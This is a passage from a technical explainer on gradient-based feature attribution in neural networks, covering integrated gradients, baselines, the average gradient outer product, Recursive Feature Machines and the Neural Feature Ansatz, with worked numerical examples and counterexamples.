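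Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by visually inspecting 200 images. They found its maps more coherent than those of plain saliency or integrated gradients, but a more coherent map isn't necessarily more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, which introduces more noise.

### When the output is flat

The four methods differ most when an output has saturated, meaning that it has stopped responding to an input that helped to produce it. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input:

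f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. With a baseline of 0, the line to the example runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the entire change in the output.

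| Method | What it measures | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Response to a small change | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Estimated loss of output if the input went to zero | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output since the baseline | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope nearby | 0.02 |

The SmoothGrad figure assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which moves about 2 per cent of the noisy copies below 1, where the slope is 1. Averaging nearby gradients solves saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region.

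In practice, a sum over m points replaces the continuous average:

```
total = 0
for k = 1 ... m:
    point = baseline + (k − 0.5)/m × (x − baseline)
    total = total + input gradient of f at point
IG = (x − baseline) × total / m
check that the sum of IG is close to f(x) − f(baseline)
```

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They evaluate the gradient at the end of each interval. In the example, doing this with 20 steps gives 0.9 if the software sets the slope at the corner to zero. The midpoints used here give exactly 1.

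Saliency and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. The rescaling of ReLU units described earlier therefore leaves both scores unchanged, although it can reverse a ranking by weight gradient.

### What depends on the baseline

In the saturation example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and any baseline of 1 or more lowers it to 0. All three scores are correct, since each is measured against a different baseline.

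The baseline can also change how the inputs rank, even in a linear model. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the example (1, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first, but a baseline of (0, 2.5) gives 2 and 0.5, which puts x₁ first. An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so the black ball scores zero with a black baseline, just as it does with gradient times input.

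Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output and no signal, such as a black image for an image classifier or all-zero embeddings for text. A near-zero output isn't enough, because a slightly altered picture of a microscope might also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. For standardised tabular data, a baseline of zeros sets every feature to its mean, so the scores explain how an example's output differs from the output at those means.

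GradientSHAP averages over many baselines, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, compared it with saliency and integrated gradients. Their networks estimated properties of simulated universes, such as matter density, from maps of where the matter lay. The saliency maps were noisy and less conclusive. The other two methods gave similar maps, with high scores in dense clusters and deep voids, and the researchers continued with integrated gradients partly because it needed less computation.

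Even with an agreed baseline, how the output is divided among the inputs can be a matter of convention. Suppose f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the example is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the example. The Shapley value, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, though they had argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove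 uniqueness under four different sets of conditions.

### From one example to the data set

Ranking features for a whole data set requires combining the gradients from many examples. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, averaged the signed gradients of a network that classified film reviews from the words they contained. "Excellent" had the highest average, 0.096, and "worst" the lowest, −0.160. A linear classifier that used these averages as its weights agreed with the network on 99.6 per cent of 25,000 test reviews, so the network was behaving almost linearly.

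In a less linear model, signed gradients can cancel, as they did for the target x₁² earlier. Suppose that

f(x) = ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½x₃

and that the inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The input gradient is (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, ½). Its first two entries are positive as often as negative, so the average is (0, 0, ½), and x₃ appears to be the only input that matters.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids the cancellation by multiplying before averaging. For each example, it multiplies every entry of the input gradient by every other entry and by itself, and then averages the resulting tables over the data. In the example, the AGOP is:

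| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| x₂ | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The diagonal entries are averages of squared gradients, so positive and negative values can't cancel. Their square roots are the root-mean-square input gradients, about 1.41, 1.41 and 0.5, so x₁ and x₂ now rank above x₃. The −2 entry is negative because the gradients for x₁ and x₂ always have opposite signs.

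The eigenvectors of the AGOP describe combinations of inputs. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small step changes the output most, in the root-mean-square sense. Here it is proportional to (1, −1, 0), with an eigenvalue of 4. The direction (1, 1, 0) has an eigenvalue of zero, because raising x₁ and x₂ together doesn't change their difference. The diagonal alone shows that the model uses both inputs, but not that it uses only their difference.

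```
J = input gradients of the output     # N rows, one column per input
AGOP = transpose(J) · J / N
score = square root of the AGOP's diagonal
```

For a model with several outputs, the definition in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) amounts to summing the gradient outer product matrices of the separate outputs. Like any input gradient, the result depends on the units of the inputs. Multiplying each diagonal entry by the variance of its input removes this dependence.

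The idea comes from statistics, and *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to papers from 1989 and 2001. It became prominent in deep learning through *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* by Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), which proposed that a trained layer's neural feature matrix is proportional to its AGOP. One of their networks was 90.8 per cent accurate at judging from photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick. The diagonal of its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Giving every test image the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 per cent, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 per cent, to slightly above chance.

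For colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, the full matrix has about 764 million entries, while the diagonal has 27,648. The column means of J² give the diagonal directly. Ranking inputs with either form assumes that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that ordinary image classifiers can grossly violate this assumption.

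### Recursive Feature Machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also turned the AGOP into a training method, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It uses a kernel model, which predicts an example's label from its similarity to each training example. Similarity falls with distance, and the squared distance between examples x and z is (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), where M is a matrix that sets how much each input counts. Training has four steps:

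1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit the kernel model to the training data.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model.
4. Replace M with the AGOP, or commonly with its square root, and return to step 2.

When M is the AGOP from the example, two data points are at distance zero if one is higher by 1 in both x₁ and x₂, so the model treats them as identical. If one is higher by 1 in x₁ and lower by 1 in x₂, the distance is √8, or about 2.8. The next fit can therefore focus on x₁ − x₂. *DANCE* (2026), which uses RFM as a feature extractor, runs several rounds and keeps the one that predicts best on validation data.

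In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) report an average test accuracy of 85.10 per cent for RFM over 120 tabular data sets, against 83.71 per cent for the same type of kernel without reweighting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found nearly the same gap on 121 data sets, where neural networks averaged 79.4 per cent and took five hours, compared with 40 minutes for RFM. The 1.39-point gain is evidence that the AGOP contains useful information about the inputs, but an average over data sets doesn't show that the AGOP ranks the inputs correctly in any particular data set.

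RFM can also find inputs that matter only in combination. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained it on sparse parities with 50 inputs, and the AGOP identified the relevant inputs using 500 examples when there were two, 5,000 when there were three and 50,000 when there were four. Once a kernel model has partly learned the product x₁x₂, its gradient with respect to x₁ varies with x₂, so the average gradient is close to zero but the average squared gradient isn't.

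### When most of the AGOP is noise

The AGOP describes the fitted model, so it can reveal a relevant direction only if the model has begun to use it. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, prove how badly this can fail in many dimensions. Their proposition has these conditions:

- The d inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.
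- The label is a purely quadratic function of the inputs and depends only on a fixed number of directions, however large d becomes.
- The model is kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on complexity), and its kernel contains only quadratic terms.
- The number of examples n grows more slowly than d², at most in proportion to d^(2−δ) for some fixed δ above zero.

As d grows, the share of the AGOP's total (the sum of its diagonal) that lies in the relevant directions then tends to zero. Averaging the AGOP over unlimited fresh data doesn't prevent this, because the noise is in the fitted model. A quadratic function of d inputs has d(d+1)/2 coefficients, and with too few examples the fit contains noise in all of them, while only about d of them involve the relevant directions. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the relevant share is roughly 2 per cent.

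An input can be ranked correctly even if its diagonal entry is a small share of the total. Suppose that the label depends on only one input, again with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples. That input's diagonal entry is roughly 25 times the average of the others, so it probably still ranks first, but the other 999 entries together make up about 98 per cent of the total. This is a more serious problem for RFM than for someone reading the ranking, because RFM uses the whole matrix to measure distance, and the many small entries can outweigh the large one.

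Keeping only the leading eigenvectors discards most of this noise. Dandi and colleagues show that the leading eigenvectors of a simpler matrix, the average of y·xxᵀ, recover the relevant directions once n is well above d log d. Computing this matrix uses the labels directly, so it doesn't require a fitted model.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove a more favourable result for the AGOP's own leading eigenvectors, with inputs of +1 or −1. If the target is a degree-four polynomial whose terms up to degree two involve every relevant direction, their kernel model needs on the order of d⁴ examples to predict accurately, but only slightly more than d² for the leading eigenvectors to recover those directions. The two results are compatible because a purely quadratic target has no linear terms from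 which to recover the directions, so this theorem also requires more than d² examples in that case.

The guarantee requires the relevant directions to be spread over many inputs, so it doesn't cover a target that depends on just a few of them. This limits its use for ranking raw inputs.

Repeating the RFM steps may not correct a poor start. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* shows that, when the predictor is linear, later rounds stay within the subspace already found and only reweight the directions inside it.

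*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) compared RFM with neural networks on mathematical tasks such as addition and multiplication modulo 61. RFM did worse than the networks when some training labels were wrong, when some kinds of example were much more common than others, or when the numbers had a complicated encoding. The paper's method transforms the training labels, which closed some or all of the gap and sometimes put RFM ahead. The tests only covered mathematical problems, so they don't show whether transforming the labels would improve input rankings on ordinary tabular data.

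### Adding up saliency during training

All the scores so far describe a model at fixed weights. Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2019), in *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation*, instead followed input gradients through training. Their networks outlined brain tumours using four types of MRI scan per patient. Two, BRAVO and post-contrast CUBE, were taken after the injection of a contrast agent. The others were a pre-injection CUBE scan and a FLAIR scan, which shows fluid.

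At each training step, the researchers took the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image and summed its absolute values over each scan type. The running total of these sums is the cumulative saliency. BRAVO often finished with the largest total, but the curves varied between four runs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The runs became much more consistent when the researchers randomly blanked out whole scan types during training. FLAIR's total grew slowly, and the totals for the other three scan types grew at about the same rate.

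The scans had similar totals but were not equally hard to replace. A network trained with blanking had a detection score of 45 with all the scans. The score fell to 37 without BRAVO, 38 without pre-contrast CUBE, 42 without post-contrast CUBE and 44 without FLAIR. Yi and colleagues suggest that post-contrast CUBE was easier to do without because BRAVO captures similar information.

Cumulative saliency is summed over training, but it doesn't measure how much the network learns from an input, because the gradient of the loss with respect to an input is zero while the weights on that input are zero. In the earlier linear model with target 2x₁, x₁ therefore adds nothing to cumulative saliency at the first step, when the gradient of its weight is largest.

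The total also depends on how long training takes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the cumulative saliency of x₁ approaches 2.67. With a learning rate of 0.25, it approaches 6.86, because the model spends more steps with both a nonzero weight and a nonzero error. In both cases w₁ moves from 0 to 2 and the final model is the same. Multiplying each step's saliency by the learning rate before summing removes most of the difference, giving 1.33 and 1.71. The scaled total still measures how sensitive the loss was to x₁ during training, rather than how much training changed w₁.

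## How weight gradients, trained weights and input gradients are related

With weight decay, the weight gradients, the weights and the input gradients of the loss are exactly related at the end of training. The weights are only approximately related to the input gradients of the output, which saliency and the AGOP use, and this relation sometimes fails.

### The balance at convergence

Weight decay of strength λ adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The derivative of that penalty with respect to a weight w is λw. Training has converged when the derivative of the whole sum is zero, so for every weight

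data gradient = −λ × weight

The data gradient is the derivative of the loss without the penalty. Since the equation holds for every weight in an input's column, the length of the column's data gradient is λ times the length of the column. Ranking the inputs by the size of their first-layer gradients therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their first-layer weights.

In the linear model with target y = 2x₁ and weight decay λ = 0.1, the condition for w₁ is (w₁ − 2) + 0.1w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 2/1.1 = 1.818. The data gradient is 1.818 − 2 = −0.182, which is −0.1 times the weight. For x₂, both the weight and the gradient are zero. The gradient therefore distinguishes the useful input from the useless one at the end of training, which it couldn't do without weight decay.

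Reading the weights is still easier. With λ = 0.0001, a more typical strength, w₁ is 1.9998 and its data gradient is only −0.0002. If the labels contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, a gradient estimated from 10,000 fresh examples has a standard error of about 0.01, 50 times the value being measured. The balance is exact only for the gradient averaged over the whole training set, and even then the gradient adds no information about the ranking beyond what the weights provide.

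The balance also depends on how the software applies the decay. If the penalty is part of the loss, the reported gradient includes the penalty's gradient and is zero for every weight at convergence. Adam is often used with decay applied separately from the gradient. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that the weights then converge to minus the optimiser's update divided by λ, so the update replaces the gradient in the equation.

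Suppose an optimiser uses only the sign of the gradient, again with λ = 0.1. The weight on x₁ swings narrowly around 2. About 60 per cent of the updates push it up and 40 per cent push it down, which gives an average update of −0.2, or −λ times the weight. The raw gradient depends only on the width of the swings, so it shrinks as the learning rate does and does not indicate how important x₁ is.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* also notes that constant decay can keep the weights away from the minimum of the ordinary loss. Here, it holds w₁ at 1.818 instead of 2. The paper proposes reducing the decay in step with the learning rate. As the decay and learning rate approach zero, the data gradient does too, so only the weights can still be used for a ranking.

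### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues extend the balance to input gradients. The data gradient of a layer is the average of δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal, so at convergence

average of δxᵀ = −λW

Multiply both sides on the left by Wᵀ. Since Wᵀδ is the input gradient of the loss, the result is

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (input gradient of the loss) × xᵀ

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem. Its left side is the neural feature matrix, whose diagonal gives the squared size of the weights on each input.

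In the example, the squared weight on x₁ is 1.818² = 3.306. The error is −0.182x₁, so the input gradient of the loss is −0.182 × 1.818 × x₁ = −0.3306x₁. Multiplying by x₁ and averaging gives −0.3306, and dividing by −0.1 gives 3.306. The table compares the two sides at earlier points in training.

| Weight on x₁ | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.818 | 3.306 | 3.306 |

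The two sides are also equal when the weights are zero, before the model has learned anything, because multiplying by Wᵀ makes both sides zero. The original balance between the data gradient and the weights is therefore a better test of whether training has converged.

On the diagonal, the theorem equates the squared size of the weights on input j with −1/λ times the average of xⱼ·∂L/∂xⱼ, which is gradient times input applied to the loss instead of the output. At convergence, inputs rank the same way by the size of their weight gradients, the size of their weights or the size of this average. A negative value on the right side's diagonal indicates that training hasn't converged, since a squared size can't be negative.

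The theorem holds for any loss and any layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, but it requires nonzero weight decay because otherwise its right side divides by zero. Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked it on ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss was close to zero. The theorem's right side generally had a higher correlation with the neural feature matrix than the AGOP did, but the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end.

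### How the weights grow before convergence

A related formula applies at every step. *The Reference Matters* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes a network's weights, derives the effect of one gradient step on WᵀW. Write A for the average of the loss's input gradient times xᵀ. For a small learning rate η,

change in WᵀW ≈ −η(A + Aᵀ)

The squared size of the weights on input j therefore changes by about −2η times the average of xⱼ·∂L/∂xⱼ. Weight decay shrinks it by about 2ηλ times its current value. The Features at Convergence Theorem describes the point at which these two changes cancel.

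Adding up the changes over training gives the total growth in squared weight size. In the linear model without decay, w₁ grows from 0 to 2, so its square grows by 4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the approximate changes add up to 3.90. With a learning rate of 0.5, they add up to only 2.67, because the approximation omits an η² term that accounts for the remaining 1.33. This running total measures what training did to the weights much more closely than cumulative saliency does. Unlike cumulative saliency, it keeps the signs and multiplies by the input and the learning rate.

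For a fine-tuned model, the sum of the changes is the new WᵀW minus the original WᵀW, so the two sets of weights are enough to compute it.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Saliency and the AGOP use input gradients of the output, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proposal by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that a layer's neural feature matrix is proportional to its AGOP is known as the Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer.) Its more general version allows a power s:

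WᵀW is proportional to AGOPˢ, for some s > 0

Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. So if the ansatz holds, the weights and the gradients of the output with respect to the inputs identify the same combinations of inputs.

Trained weights and input gradients can still rank individual inputs differently. For f(x) = ½(x₁ − x₂)² + 1.2x₃, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the diagonal of the AGOP is (2, 2, 1.44), so x₃ ranks last. The diagonal of its square root is (1, 1, 1.2), so x₃ ranks first. The order changes because the square root reduces the eigenvalue shared by x₁ and x₂ from 4 to 2, but reduces x₃'s only from 1.44 to 1.2. In a network that satisfied the ansatz exactly with s = ½, x₃ would therefore rank first by weight size and last by input gradient.

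Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz with s = 1 on CelebA face photographs. The correlation between the first layer's neural feature matrix and its AGOP was 0.993 for detecting stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. On 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, so the result applies to what the network learned and not necessarily to the raw weights of an ordinary network.

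The two matrices also agreed when a network had learned a shortcut. In one test, the researchers joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. Both matrices showed that the network relied mainly on the digit, and their correlation was 0.85. In another test, truck images had a gold star in the corner and plane images had a black one, and both diagonals were large only at the star.

The first layer's weights can contain such information only if training changes them. The researchers also trained a network to detect glasses with its first layer frozen at random values. It fitted the training images as well as a fully trained network but did worse on new ones. A frozen layer's neural feature matrix is the same whatever the task, so it can't be used to rank the inputs. The AGOP, however, still describes the function that the later layers have learned.

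### Why the two matrices resemble each other

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain part of the agreement with an identity. Let d be the derivative of the output with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The input gradient of the output is Wᵀd, so its outer product is WᵀddᵀW. Averaging over the data gives

AGOP = WᵀKW

where K is the average of ddᵀ. The neural feature matrix is the same expression without K. Because W appears on both sides of each matrix, some correlation is automatic, and if K were the identity matrix the two would be equal.

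To see how much of the correlation is automatic, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, with additional, irrelevant inputs. The correlation was 0.93, although K was far from the identity. They then replaced K with a matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and the correlation fell to 0.53. A correlation near 0.5 in this test is therefore not evidence of a learned relation. The rest of the correlation came from K and W having similar directions.

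Weight gradients produce this similarity. Each example changes W in proportion to its error times dxᵀ, and K is built from the same vectors d, so gradient descent tends to add weight in the directions where K is already large. The researchers confirmed this by separating the change in the weights from their initial values. The correlation computed from the change alone was close to 1 early in training and consistently higher than the correlation computed from the full weights. The full-weight correlation caught up in most experiments as the initial weights mattered less.

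They proved that the correlation at the start of training approaches 1 for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the target has a linear part. They also built data sets with a low correlation by choosing labels that gave the two matrices different structures at the start of training, and their theory accurately predicted the correlation.

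Large initial weights can hide what a network has learned. In the paper's experiments with large initial weights and ordinary training, the neural feature matrix stayed close to the identity, and the AGOP showed the relevant inputs only faintly. Fixing the length of each layer's step, with long steps in the first layer and very short ones elsewhere, brought the correlation close to 1 whatever the size of the initial weights. It also made both matrices more similar to the gradient outer product of the true target, which is better evidence of a good ranking than their similarity to each other.

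In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) place the ansatz within a broader hypothesis that a layer's activations, weights and gradients align with one another during training. In their theory, the crucial condition for this alignment is a balance between gradient noise and regularisation, such as weight decay. They predict that when the alignment breaks down, the three quantities are related by power laws instead.

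Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer another explanation for why the ansatz often works. For a common class of kernel models, they write both the AGOP and a matrix based on their theorem as sums over pairs of training examples. The terms are identical except for a factor that measures how similar the two examples are. On addition modulo 61, the two matrices' versions of that factor were almost proportional. That may also be why Recursive Feature Machines perform about equally well with either matrix. They averaged 85.22 per cent accuracy with the theorem's matrix and 85.10 per cent with the AGOP.

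### What is proved for linear networks

The ansatz is a theorem for networks without activation functions. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a linear network with L layers satisfies

W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

throughout training with very small steps, provided that the layers start out balanced. Neighbouring layers are balanced if WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. With two layers, the input gradient of the output is the product W₂W₁ for every example, so the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. Balance allows W₁W₁ᵀ to replace W₂ᵀW₂, which gives (W₁ᵀW₁)². Taking the square root completes the proof for L = 2, a case that had already been proved. Further layers repeat the substitution.

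For example, suppose a network has a single hidden unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, multiplies the sum by v, and fits 2x₁ + x₂. Balance requires v² = w₁² + w₂², so v is about 1.50 and the first-layer weights are about 1.34 and 0.67. The AGOP has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Its matrix square root has about 1.79 and 0.45 on the diagonal, which are the squares of the first-layer weights.

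In a deep network, differences in first-layer weight size can look small even when the output is much more sensitive to some input features than to others. If one eigenvalue of the AGOP is 100 times another, the corresponding eigenvalues of the neural feature matrix differ by a factor of 10 in a two-layer network but only 2.5 in a five-layer one.

Networks rarely start out balanced. Without weight decay, the difference between WₗWₗᵀ and Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ stays constant during training with very small steps. Weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. This can be slow. In one set of experiments, Tansley and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 1.9 million steps, which by this formula still leaves about 2 per cent of the original imbalance. The matrices aligned faster with momentum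 and more slowly in deeper networks.

In a network with five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, the linear part's two matrices had a cosine similarity of 1.000 after training. (Cosine similarity compares two matrices entry by entry, ignoring their overall scale.) But the similarity was already 0.915 before training, when the weights were random. A high value alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything, so it should be compared with the value before training.

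### A small network that breaks the ansatz

With nonlinear units, the ansatz can fail even when the network fits the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

with inputs that are equally likely to fall in each of the four quadrants. Two ReLU units without biases can compute this function, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. Apart from swapping or rescaling the units, this is the only way for two such units to do it. The neural feature matrix is therefore the identity:

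| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |

The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and likewise for x₂. (The paper prints these conditions as "greater than 1", but it means greater than 0.) Each gradient is 1 in half the examples, and both are 1 in a quarter of them, so the AGOP is:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 2/4 |

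The AGOP's eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. No positive power makes them equal, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity. The diagonals of the two matrices agree and rank the two inputs equally, but the matrices differ in how they combine the inputs.

Adding a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 leaves the function unchanged, but the neural feature matrix becomes (2, 1; 1, 2), exactly four times the AGOP. The ansatz now holds with s = 1 because of a unit that doesn't affect the output. Weight decay would gradually shrink that unit's incoming weights to zero, since the gradient of the data loss with respect to them is zero.

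Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies a weaker condition, that the two matrices share a set of eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. The two-unit network meets this condition because every vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, but Nyström finds that training doesn't guarantee it in general. In the experiments, the relative error fell about a thousandfold, but one measure of the mismatch between the weights and the slopes of the units' activation functions did not fall. The two matrices can also agree while the hidden units remain mismatched, because multiplying by the weights suppresses some of the differences.

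### Common examples and rare ones

The other counterexample changes which inputs come first. Boix-Adsera and colleagues use four inputs and the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every example is x = (1, 1, 0, 0), but on average 1 in 100,000 has each input drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer of 10 units that square their weighted sums. After a million steps of training with weight decay, the AGOP's cosine similarity to the neural feature matrix was below 0.068, while the theorem's matrix reached 0.994.

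The common example has an input gradient of (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), because x₃ and x₄ are both zero and each is the other's slope. The gradients for x₃ and x₄ are large only in the rare examples, which count for almost nothing in an average over the data. The weights follow a different rule. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that can compute the function, and the x₃x₄ term needs larger weights than the x₁x₂ term because its coefficient is 50 times as large. For a network of this kind that fits the target exactly with the smallest possible weights, the values are:

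| | Diagonal of the AGOP | Squared weight size, relative to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.0004 | 1 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.00002 | 14 |

The AGOP ranks x₁ and x₂ first by a factor of about 24, while the weights rank x₃ and x₄ first by a factor of about 14. An example's influence on the AGOP depends on how common it is, whereas the size of the trained weights depends on what the function requires. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any fixed power s, some choice of the probability, the small coefficient and the decay makes the correlation as close to zero as desired.

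The theorem still holds because it uses the gradient of the loss. Only the rare examples produce gradients that can counteract weight decay on the weights for x₃ and x₄. The network's error on those examples stays large enough to make up for how rarely they occur.

Neither ranking is wrong. For the typical example, small changes in x₁ and x₂ are the only ones that affect the output. To learn what the network does in unusual cases, one can compute a separate AGOP for them, which here would rank x₃ and x₄ far above x₁ and x₂.

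Average slopes can also be misleading when no part of the data is rare. Tansley and colleagues give the function cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 10, it never differs from x₂ by more than 0.1. But its gradient for x₁ is −10 sin(100x₁), whose average square is about 50 when x₁ is spread evenly between −π and π, compared with 1 for x₂. The AGOP therefore ranks x₁ far above x₂, even though x₂ determines nearly all of the output. The example also shows that a model can fit a target's values closely without matching its gradients.

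### When the weights contain more than the function

The weights and the AGOP can still differ after a network has learned the right directions. In work from late 2026, Kumar trained networks with Muon on targets that depended on only a few directions in the input space. Late in training, the networks' output depended mostly on those directions, which accounted for 83 to 90 per cent of the AGOP's total but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weights.

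This rules out the ansatz with s = 1 for those networks, but Kumar didn't test other powers. A square root alone could produce a gap of about this size. If 8 relevant directions share 85 per cent of the AGOP's total equally and 42 others share the rest equally, taking the square root lowers the relevant share to about 51 per cent. Muon's updates may also contribute to the gap, because they spread each step over all the gradient's directions, including the irrelevant ones.

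*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that different hidden representations of the same function have the same AGOP. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a linear target. With two units, the network can fit the target exactly only if both units' weights lie along the target's direction. With four or more, infinitely many exact fits use other directions.

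For the target y = x₁, one exact fit has two units, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Another has four:

| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, −0.866) | −1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.866) | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −1 |

Units 1 and 2 together compute 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, and units 3 and 4 compute 0.5x₁ − 0.866x₂, so the four units sum to x₁. For both networks, the diagonal of the AGOP is (1, 0). The diagonal of the neural feature matrix is (2, 0) for the two-unit network but (1, 3) for the four-unit one. Ranking features by weight size would therefore put x₂ first in the four-unit network, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

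The error is zero for every example, so without weight decay every weight gradient is zero and training would never correct the four-unit network. Weight decay favors the two-unit solution because its squared weights add up to 4 instead of 8. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that in every solution with the smallest total squared weight, the active units lie along the target's direction.

They also prove that stochastic gradient descent finds such a solution without weight decay if the initial weights are small enough. Every unit turns towards the target's direction while the network's output is still negligible, and only afterwards do the units grow to their final size. In all 60 test runs, with 4, 16 or 64 units, the units aligned before the network fitted the target. The result covers linear targets and small initial weights, so for an ordinary network it is still sensible to check a ranking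 by weight size against input gradients.

Rescaling ReLU units creates a simpler version of the same problem. In the network for max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes the diagonal of the neural feature matrix from (1, 1) to (4, 1) but leaves the AGOP unchanged.

### Training feature attribution

The results so far relate weight gradients to input gradients through a network's weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the two kinds of gradient in one calculation to find which parts of which training images influenced a given prediction. It builds on training data attribution, which scores whole training examples by their influence on a prediction.

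The influence score comes from weight gradients. A small gradient step that lowers the loss on a training example also lowers the loss on a test example if the two weight gradients point in similar directions. Bacha and George measure this by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, using all the network's weights. They then differentiate the cosine with respect to the pixels of the training image:

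```
g_test  = weight gradient of the loss on the test image
g_train = weight gradient of the loss on the training image
S       = cosine of the angle between g_test and g_train
map     = derivative of S with respect to the training pixels
```

The last line is the input gradient of a quantity computed from weight gradients. It shows which training pixels, if altered, would most change the example's influence. The researchers smooth the resulting map with SmoothGrad.

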